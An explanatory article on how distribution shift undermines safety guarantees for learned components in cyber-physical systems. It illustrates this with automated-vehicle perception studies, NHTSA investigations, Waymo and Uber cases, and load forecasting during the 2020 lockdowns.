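# Distribution shift and safety guarantees for learned components in vehicles, power grids and other cyber-physical systems

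## Learned components, distribution shift and what a safety guarantee says

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, a power grid or an insulin pump, software senses and controls a physical process. Many such systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. A pedestrian detector, for example, learns from street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A load forecaster, which predicts how much electricity a grid's customers will use over the next hours or days, learns from records of past consumption and weather.

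Before such a component goes into service, engineers test it on data they have set aside, and in some cases they prove mathematically that it will keep the system within safe limits. Both kinds of result rest on assumptions about the conditions in which the component will operate. Distribution shift is a difference between the statistical distribution of a component's training or test data and that of the data it receives in operation. It can invalidate a safety guarantee even when the software has not changed.

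Cyber-physical systems sense, interpret, decide and act in a loop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes these stages for autonomous machines. Sensors record the surroundings, perception components turn the recordings into objects and quantities that the software can use, a planner picks a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. The action changes the physical world, and the sensors then record the result.

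The pedestrian detector works at the interpreting stage, where it takes a camera image and returns boxes around people. The load forecaster also works at this stage, but in a slower loop, because the grid operator uses its forecast to decide which power stations to run the next day. A learned controller works at the deciding stage. It takes an estimate of the car's position and speed and returns a steering angle or a braking force. None of these outputs causes harm by itself. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the tracking software, the planner, the brakes and the pedestrian's own reactions may each make a collision less likely or more likely.

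### Covariate, concept and label shift

Write x for an input to the component and y for the correct output. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each input occurring together with each correct output, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The standard vehicle example, which Hodge and colleagues also use, is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a person in the road should still be labelled as a person. On the grid, a forecasting model trained on mild winters may be used during a long cold spell. Customers respond to a temperature of −15 °C as they would have before, but the training data include very few such days.

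Covariate shift can raise a component's error rate even though its answer to every single input is unchanged. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the failure probability of a learned model f as

Pr(error) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)

where 1_f(x) equals 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 otherwise. The distribution of inputs is part of the formula. Take an invented detector that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night. If a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night, it misses 3.8% overall. Move the same detector to a night-time delivery service in which half of them do, and it misses 11%.

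In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct output. If a government lowers the default speed limit in towns from 50 to 30 km/h, the sign at the edge of town looks the same but now means a lower limit. Rooftop solar panels have a similar effect on load forecasting. After a few thousand installations, demand on the grid at noon on a sunny day in May is lower than it was under the same conditions before. Collecting more data from before the change does not help, because those data reflect the old relationship between inputs and outputs.

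In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a delivery vehicle moves from an industrial estate, where 1% of camera frames contain a pedestrian, to a shopping street, where 10% do. Pedestrians look the same in both places. In a power grid, a classifier might identify the type of fault on a line from the voltage and current waveforms. If the utility stops cutting back trees, faults from branches become more common, but each type of fault produces the same waveforms as before.

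Label shift matters for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a dim upright shape is ten times as likely to appear in a frame with a pedestrian as in a frame without one. By Bayes' rule, such a shape has a 9% chance of being a pedestrian on the industrial estate and a 53% chance on the shopping street. A detector whose confidence scores were right for the estate would give scores that were far too low on the street. P(y | x) therefore changes under label shift as well, so the types of shift are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Hodge and colleagues also illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class of object, for which a trained classifier has no correct output.

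The causes they list are often mundane. A camera blurs, or its mounting loosens and vibrates. One software module uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Fog is thicker than the designers expected. The training data may also be unbalanced from the start, because some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record. Owners also move machines to places they weren't built for. A car designed for American roads and imported into Britain is exposed to different weather, vehicles and road layouts all at once. Real shifts are probably mixtures like this more often than clean cases of one type.

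### The operational design domain

Designers state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend a system to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its definition of an ODD covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The UN's draft global rules on automated driving were similar. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, manufacturers would have to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users they expect.

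Aviation has borrowed the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) and applies it to individual learned components as well as whole aircraft. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) consider a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Their ODD has four conditions: the runway has standard markings; the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within set angles; nothing hides the runway; and it is clear daylight, without fog or rain. They checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of a public landing dataset against the approach cone alone, found that only about 64% lay inside it, and removed the rest before training.

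Part of the difficulty is that people state an ODD in terms of the world (rain, distance, time of day), whereas a network receives pixels. Dario and colleagues also point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the task completely. Several proposals try to address this. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the domain from recorded data, which can capture dependencies between conditions that a hand-written list would miss. However, the resulting domain will presumably tend to leave out situations that nobody recorded.

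A list of limits also leaves out how often each condition occurs. If an ODD allows night driving, a vehicle's share of driving at night can rise from a tenth to a half without the vehicle ever leaving its ODD, yet its error rate can triple, as in the invented example above. This is one reason to attach probabilities to the domain, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. Pai likewise treats a careful description of the input distribution as a key part of defining an ODD.

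A situation can therefore be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues show this in a diagram of nested regions. The largest region, W, holds everything the system could experience. It contains C, the ODD, which in turn contains M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers. M contains pockets, labelled B, where the model fails because training did not work properly.

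Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese road sign lies outside C because the designers never undertook to handle it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside C but outside M, so the car can meet an unfamiliar input even where it was designed to drive. A sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn because of the training settings lies in B. For a car meant to drive anywhere, C equals W, and M has more to cover.

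Hodge and colleagues count both the pockets B and the uncovered part of C as out-of-distribution (OOD). Dario and colleagues reserve the term for inputs unlike the training data and call failures on familiar inputs "in-distribution errors". The narrower usage has the advantage of separating whether an input is unfamiliar from whether the component gets it wrong.

### From a model to the real machine

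A guarantee usually begins as a statement about a model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, describes what connects that statement to the real system. It identifies four ingredients: the real system w, its environment e, the design-time model m, and the offline material (written d here) used in the design, such as training sets and calibration logs.

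An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of m and d. Engineers can establish it at a desk, with a theorem prover for instance. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable statement about w and e, the real system in its real surroundings. An assumption, A, is a condition that ties the two pairs together and that could turn out true or false. The relation between them is an implication:

(m and d satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m and d satisfy A) ⇒ (w and e satisfy G)

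Suppose engineers prove that a learned steering controller keeps a simulated car within half a metre of the lane centre, assuming a tyre friction coefficient of at least 0.6. On dry asphalt the assumption is true, so the result also applies to the real car if the rest of the model is accurate. On ice the assumption is false, so the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the real car will stay within half a metre of the centre.

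The car may still stay in its lane through the icy bend when the assumption fails, but the engineers have lost their reason for expecting it to. Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for the guarantee, which is a little stronger than their formula. The formula is an implication, so when the assumption is false, the conclusion can be either true or false.

"No distribution shift" is an assumption of this kind, and Li and colleagues use it as their worked example. It involves all four ingredients, requiring that the real system's observations in its environment follow the same distribution as the offline data used for training and calibration. One guarantee that depends on it comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to put an error margin around each prediction, with a stated probability that the true value falls within it. A load forecaster might have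 a margin of ±400 megawatts and a stated probability of 90%. After the solar panels arrive, the 90% still describes last year's data but may be badly wrong for next week.

Statistical tests are better at refuting the assumption that the distribution has not shifted than at confirming it. A test that detects no shift may have had too little data, and it covers only the period from which the data came. The assumption also constrains how often conditions occur, as well as their range, so it can fail even while the system stays within its operational design domain (ODD).

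### Unfamiliar input, component error, hazard and harm

A distribution shift makes unfamiliar inputs more common, but there are several steps between an unfamiliar input and harm. The component may make an error, which is a wrong output. That error may create a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that could lead to harm, meaning injury or damage.

An unfamiliar input can occur without an error, an error without a hazard, and a hazard without harm. If a pedestrian crosses during carnival in a costume unlike anything in the training data and the detector still finds them, the input is unfamiliar but there is no error. If the detector misses someone in a single frame at 80 metres, but the tracking software fills in the missing detection and the car slows as it should, the error creates no hazard. If the detector misses a person for two full seconds and the car drives on at speed towards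 the crossing, there is a hazard, but no harm occurs if the pedestrian notices and steps back.

A learned component can also fail without distribution shift, and a system can be unsafe even when its learned component works correctly. For example, a detector can fail on an ordinary image, and a car with a flawless detector can be unable to stop on ice.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting wrong predictions. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that software monitoring a neural network should be judged by the wrong predictions it catches, and that good scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. The runway experiment of Dario and colleagues supports this. They added synthetic fog to the test images and compared simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges,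 with those of the training data. In the heaviest fog, this check flagged about 95% of the images as unfamiliar, yet the network handled about 71% of them correctly, even though its ODD excludes such weather.

The network got 12.7% of the ordinary test images wrong even though they passed both the check for unfamiliarity and the check on the approach cone. More refined checks would change these numbers, and the standard for a correct answer was strict, since the predicted box had to overlap closely with the true one. Even so, the network was wrong on some images that passed the checks and right on some that failed.

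Pai calculates how often a network's errors on single images would lead to a hazard, in this case a missed No Entry sign. As an aircraft taxis towards a restricted area, the network searches camera images for the sign so that the system can warn the crew. The safety assessment allows fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. No image detector is that reliable on single images, but this one doesn't need to be, because the system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them show a detection. Pai concludes that a 10% miss rate on single images is acceptable. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000 operations, a quarter of the limit.

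By the same formula, if the miss rate per image drifts from 10% to 20%, the system misses about 4 signs in 1,000, which is nearly 80 times the rate before the drift and roughly twenty times the allowance. The assumption that images fail independently matters even more. Low sun or a dirty lens tends to spoil all 12 images together, and in the extreme case where they all fail or all succeed, a 10% miss rate per image means a 10% miss rate per sign. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and warns that the miss rate may change as the inputs drift. Engineers use the calculation to set requirements and then have to verify the component on realistic image sequences.

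The crew look out for the sign themselves and are the main protection against a collision, so the safety assessment rates the loss of the alert as minor. The same network in an aircraft without a crew would need a new assessment and probably a much stricter target.

The European regulation on automated vehicles covers hazards from malfunctioning parts under functional safety and hazards that arise without a system fault under operational safety. It lists missed detections, fog and low sun among the causes of the second kind. Many dangerous errors of learned components belong in this second category. A detector can miss a pedestrian while all the hardware and code are working as designed, so a search for broken parts will not find the problem.

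A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It includes requirements for each learned component, derived from the hazards the component could contribute to, and the assumptions under which the evidence holds. Hodge and colleagues emphasise that the argument must be maintained for as long as the system is in operation.

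## Road vehicles: unfamiliar conditions and rare situations

US regulators publish recall reports and crash investigations, so there is a fairly detailed public record of road vehicle failures in uncommon conditions. Researchers also run controlled experiments in which they change one condition, such as brightness, and measure how much worse a perception model performs. These experiments measure component errors, but not the harm those errors would cause on the road. Investigations start from a crash or near miss, but people outside the company often have trouble telling which piece of software went wrong.

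A recall shows that a vehicle behaved unsafely, often in an uncommon situation, but it does not prove that distribution shift in a learned component was the cause. The planning rules may have ranked two dangers wrongly, the map may have been out of date, or the designers may never have written a requirement for the situation.

### Glare, fog, dust and darkness

Poor visibility can cause a camera-based detector to fail in two ways. Light fog lowers the contrast of an image, but a person can still make out the car ahead. A network trained mostly on clear images may miss that car because the pixels are unfamiliar, and more foggy training images would probably help. Low sun can saturate the camera sensor, leaving plain white where the car should be in the image. More training cannot help when the image contains no trace of the car, so the vehicle needs another sensor, a lower speed or a driver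 who takes over in time.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of performance in models that turn images from a car's six cameras into a three-dimensional layout of nearby objects. The training data came from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They digitally altered the nuScenes test images to imitate fog, snow, darkness, excess brightness and several camera faults, each at three levels of severity, and did not retrain or otherwise change the models.

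Their metric was the nuScenes detection score, where higher is better and 1 is perfect. Half of it comes from average precision, which falls when a model misses objects or reports objects that are not there. The other half comes from errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Two of the models, DETR3D and BEVFormer, had these scores, averaged over the three levels of severity:

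| Test images | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Excess brightness | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Fog | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Darkness | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Snow | 0.19 | 0.19 |

BEVFormer lost about half its score in simulated darkness and almost two thirds in simulated snow. It clearly outperformed the other model on unaltered images but did slightly worse in the dark, so a manufacturer comparing the two only on familiar data would have chosen the model whose score fell further in darkness. Simulated snow differs from real snow, though, and the simulated darkness has no headlights. The drop in score also can't be converted into a number of collisions, since some of the lost points come from objects far from the car's path.

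*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), by the same group, tested 12 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Some developers want to use these models for driving decisions. The study used 20,498 questions about driving scenes and 17 test settings, including clean images, degraded images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were degraded or missing, because they could draw on general knowledge and the wording of the question. A model whose score barely changes in fog may therefore have been making little use of the images in clear weather either.

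The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs in poor visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. A degradation detection system is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice opening that analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency was also looking at six more recent incidents that might be related.

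According to the notice, glare or airborne material impaired the cameras' view in the crashes the agency had reviewed, and the degradation detection system either did not detect this or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's replies, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. At 65 miles per hour a car travels 29 metres every second and needs roughly 60 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road, so an alert in the last second leaves too little distance to stop by braking alone.

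Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA noted that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD on, so the count of nine may be too low.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by 12 August. The agency asked how many examples in the training, validation and test sets of two versions of the degradation software show fog, glare or airborne dust. If there are very few, the software meant to warn of unfamiliar conditions was itself facing unfamiliar inputs. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed one degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which bears on how drivers respond to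 the alert. The investigation was open at that point, and no recall or closure had been reported by early December.

The agency found from the crash data that FSD alerted drivers late and lost track of vehicles ahead, but it has not yet decided whether these problems amount to a defect. Distribution shift is an inference, because the same evidence would fit a camera so dazzled that no network could have found the car ahead, or an alert threshold that Tesla set too high in order to avoid false alarms. The nine crashes don't give a crash rate for fog or glare, since nobody has published how many miles drivers covered with FSD in those conditions. The agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather.

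The investigation largely excludes ordinary darkness. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights can deal with darkness and wipers with rain. Darkness did far more damage than fog in the experiment with altered images, but this may be due as much to the missing headlights as to the models.

### Rare objects and road layouts

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

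The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away at 44 miles per hour, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, picked her up shortly afterwards. From then on the classification kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Unidentified object | Stationary |
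| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unidentified object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unidentified object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

A design choice in the prediction software made the classification errors dangerous. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software ignored her previous movement and predicted her path from the new class. It expected a bicycle in the next lane to continue along that lane.

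The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, so the car began to slow and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

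The NTSB found that Uber's system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It is reasonable to guess that Uber's training data included few people pushing bicycles at night, but the report's account does not depend on this. The sensors had detected her in good time, so a system that kept her tracking history when her classification changed, or that braked for any unidentified object moving towards the car's lane, could have slowed much earlier with the same faulty classifier.

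Manufacturers usually respond to rare situations by collecting more driving data. NHTSA asked Tesla to confirm or correct public statements including the claim that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". The mileage part of this argument has some force, because at that rate the fleet would meet a situation that arises once in 100 million miles about twice a day. But a person or software must find those two recordings among the rest and establish what the car should have done. According to NHTSA, Tesla could not consistently identify even the crashes in which FSD was running, and a crash is much easier to find than an odd object beside the road.

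A vehicle can also detect a rare condition and respond wrongly. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled vehicles in May 2026 because of how they responded to flooded roads. According to the company's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the vehicle might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane with water that could be too deep to cross. The error was apparently in the vehicle's response rather than its perception, so a better flood detector alone would not have removed the hazard.

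### Closed lanes and police hand signals

A lane closure can cause concept shift or covariate shift, depending on what one takes the input to be. A planner that works from a stored map receives the same lane at the same coordinates as before the closure, but the correct output has changed from "drive here" to "keep out", which is concept shift. A detector that works from camera images receives images of the cones and signs. Such images are uncommon, but the correct output for them has not changed, so this is covariate shift.

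Waymo has twice recalled vehicles over closed freeway lanes. The first recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is Waymo's own account of the recall, which the agency requires from manufacturers. Waymo filed it on 17 June and amended it on 2 July, and both versions describe the defect the same way.

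According to the account, one vehicle in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven vehicles drove between cones marking off a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo says that the Phoenix vehicles did not recognise the signs. It says that in the Bay Area the driving system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

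The "and/or" leaves open which part of the software failed, and Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. If the system did not recognise the zone, the error was in perception, and unfamiliar arrangements of cones might explain it. If it recognised the zone but drove in to get away from something else, the error was in the planner's ranking of hazards, and perfect recognition would not have kept the car out.

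The remedy addressed both possibilities. New software recognized freeway construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and reduced speed when the vehicle detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help a vehicle that had entered a zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

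Waymo's vehicles kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's second recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three vehicles drove into an active construction zone, and a day later another briefly used the shoulder as it tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide on 18 November, which left its fleet mainly on local roads and minor state highways (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

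Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November for 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now, the company has removed freeways from the operational design domain (ODD), which avoids the hazard whether the fault lies in recognition, planning or the map.

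The June update evidently did not eliminate the failure, and it is unclear whether the update reduced it. Waymo's fleet had grown, and the incident counts do not include how many freeway miles the vehicles drove or how many closures they passed safely. It is also unclear whether the autumn incidents came from the same faults as the spring ones. Plausibly, engineers fixed the arrangements of signs and cones they had on record, and the vehicles then met different ones. That would be an example of distribution shift, but the public documents do not confirm it.

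Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its vehicles respond to police hand signals. An officer directing traffic overrides the lights and signs at an intersection, so a vehicle may need to wait at a green light. 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, gives the same total of 4,488 vehicles, all with software older than an update of 17 September. These vehicles might stop for an officer's signal but not stay stopped. The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, the vehicle had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

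The vehicle had responded correctly to the gesture at first, so a failure to recognise hand signals is an unlikely explanation. It seems more likely that the software dropped the instruction when the officer was no longer visible. A learned tracker might do that if long obstructions were rare in its training data. A hand-written rule that makes signals expire after a second or two might also do it, but that would be an error in the requirement rather than an effect of distribution shift. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on Waymo's recall over stopped school buses, describes a similar sequence of stopping and then setting off too early.

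### New cities and new sensors

*Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined how well lidar-based car detectors transfer between public datasets from the two countries. Accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because American cars are bigger. Lidar records only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the sizes of the cars in its training data.

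In *ST3D* (2021), Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a detector on Waymo's public dataset of American roads and tested it on KITTI, a dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe. They measured average precision for cars, in per cent, counting a detection only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70%. With the boxes compared from above, the American-trained detector scored 67.6, against 83.3 for the same detector trained on German data. With the boxes compared in three dimensions, it scored 27.5 against 73.5. It was therefore finding most of the German cars but drawing boxes of the wrong height, size or vertical position around them.

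Wang and colleagues had proposed a simple correction that rescales the cars in the training data to the average size in the new country. In Yang and colleagues' test, this raised the three-dimensional score from 27.5 to 59.2, about two thirds of the way to the German-trained detector's score. A second round of training on unlabelled German scans, with the detector's own confident predictions as labels, raised it to 73.4 and nearly closed the gap. Both studies are several years old and current detectors may transfer better, but the comparison shows that after a shift a detector can still find objects but get the measurements that a planner needs wrong.

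The effect of such an error on a vehicle's behaviour depends on whether the box is too long or too short, although neither study put the detectors in a moving car. A box that is too long makes the gap to the next car look smaller, so the vehicle may brake unnecessarily or fail to merge. A box that is too short, the more likely error for a detector taken from Germany to America, can make the gap look bigger, so the vehicle may pull in too close to a long pickup truck.

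KITTI's and Waymo's lidars also differ in mounting and point density, so part of the loss may come from the sensors. The size correction helps separate this effect from that of car size, because it changes only the size of the cars. Companies also replace sensors in their own fleets, which leaves them with training and test data from equipment that their new vehicles don't carry.

Tesla made a change of this kind in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Radar works much better than cameras in fog and glare, so removing it matters most in the conditions NHTSA is now investigating. The agency has asked Tesla for its reduced-visibility tests from before and after the change, and for material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has not said that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

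## Power grids: changed demand, weather and network layout

An error in a load forecast usually takes hours to matter, whereas a vehicle's failure to detect a pedestrian can become a hazard within seconds. The grid operator's staff may notice the forecast error in the meantime. Supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment, but many large power stations need hours to start, so the operator uses a forecast to decide which ones to run. If demand exceeds the forecast, the operator draws on its reserve, the spare capacity it keeps ready. If demand is lower than forecast, it has paid some power stations to run unnecessarily, and customers eventually bear the cost.

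### What learned components do on a grid

Load forecasting is the most established use of learned components in power grids. The leading forecasting tool at EDF, France's main electricity supplier, is a statistical model fitted to several years of demand, calendar and weather data. In the United States, a programme manager at the Electric Power Research Institute described load-forecasting models as machine-learning algorithms that look for patterns in past data (Tomich, 2020, *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*). Forecasts of wind and solar output use similar methods, with a weather forecast as the main input.

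The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two learned tools already in use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of several kinds of model, and ERCOT runs a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

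Learned approximations of power flow, the calculation of voltages and line flows across a network, are still mostly at the research stage. ERCOT lists a related calculation only as a potential use of learned models. Its current software is slow enough to limit how many situations staff can study in real time, and a learned model might be faster. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which draws on a survey of 110 experts, argues that grid operators first need to connect scattered development and testing set-ups.

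### The lockdowns of 2020

In March 2020 governments closed offices, schools and most shops within days, which gave load forecasters an unusually clean example of concept shift. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied a model of the type EDF uses, which adds up separate effects for the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature and recent demand. They fitted it to French data from January 2012 to August 2019.

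Those data included many days like a mild Tuesday in late March, but the correct forecast for such a day had changed because weekday demand had fallen and its daily pattern now resembled a Saturday's. This was only partly concept shift, since the model's inputs included the load from the previous day and the previous week, which had also fallen. If the model had also received the share of people staying at home, the same event would have looked more like covariate shift, with that input far outside the range of the training data.

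The researchers compared the original model with several adaptive versions. One of these keeps the fitted effects but changes how much weight each receives:

y_t = θ_t · f(x_t) + ε_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t

Here y_t is the load at time t, f(x_t) lists the fitted effects for that time's inputs, θ_t holds their weights, and ε_t is random error. The second equation lets the weights drift by a random amount η_t. After each observation, a Kalman filter compares the forecast with the actual load and corrects the weights. A higher assumed variance of η_t makes the model adapt faster but also react more to noise in ordinary weeks.

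These were the average percentage errors:

| Method | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Adaptive weights | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Adaptive weights, with the lockdown date supplied | 1.26 | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination of 12 models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

For the third row, the researchers raised the variance for a single step at the start of the lockdown so that the weights could change a lot at once. This removed about a quarter of the remaining error. The improvement depended on someone knowing that something had happened and when, which was easy with a national lockdown but would be harder with a slow change in how people heat their homes.

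Even the best method had almost twice its normal error in the first month. Real forecasts were probably less accurate still, because the study used observed temperatures and so excluded weather forecast errors.

Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers also adjusted the French model by the change they had seen in Italian demand. On the first two days, this cut the model's typical error from about 3,000 to 2,000 MW. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model had an error of 6.09%, about twice that of the original model.

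The combination also contained a model that treated every day as a Saturday. Alone, it did worse than the original, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But adding it reduced the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its underestimates of demand offset the other models' overestimates.

*Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (Wang and Wang, 2021) found a similar deterioration in New York. Three kinds of neural network had errors of 2.8–3.2% before the stay-at-home order and 4.5–5.3% in the ten weeks after it. On some days the error exceeded 10%. Training the networks only on weekends from before the order reduced the later errors to 3.9–4.1%. The original training data already included these useful examples of people staying at home, but among many more working days.

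Adding daily pandemic case and death counts as inputs helped less than one might expect, and two of the networks that used them had errors above 7%. The counts were zero in all the training data from before 2020, so the networks had very few examples of how they related to demand, and that relationship was indirect.

MISO, which manages the grid in much of the central United States, and PJM, which covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, acknowledged larger forecast errors in April 2020 but reported no effect on reliability. According to Tomich, MISO's forecasts lagged behind falling demand and were therefore too high. Its planners worried more about the recovery, when the same lag could make the forecasts too low.

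### How an unseen rise in demand uses up the reserve

An example with an invented grid shows why the direction matters so much. The grid has a load of 30 GW, and its forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 600 MW, or 2% of load. The average absolute error is then about 1.6%, close to the French model's before the lockdown. The operator holds 1,800 MW of reserve against forecast errors, so a shortfall occurs if demand exceeds the forecast by more than that.

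Suppose demand then changes by b megawatts for a reason the model has not learned. The probability of a shortfall is

P(shortfall) = P(Z > (1,800 − b) / 600)

where Z is a standard normal variable.

| Unseen change in demand | Reserve left, in standard deviations | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% fall (−1,500 MW) | 5.5 | Negligible |
| None | 3 | 0.1% |
| 2% rise (+600 MW) | 2 | 2.3% |
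| 5% rise (+1,500 MW) | 0.5 | 31% |

A 5% fall in demand and a 5% rise give the same average percentage error, but the fall makes the grid wasteful, while the rise uses up most of its reserve. The French errors in the first month of lockdown were about this size, in the harmless direction. A steady bias is also more dangerous here than extra scatter. If the standard deviation of the error doubled to 1,200 MW and the average error stayed at zero, the chance of a shortfall would be 6.7%.

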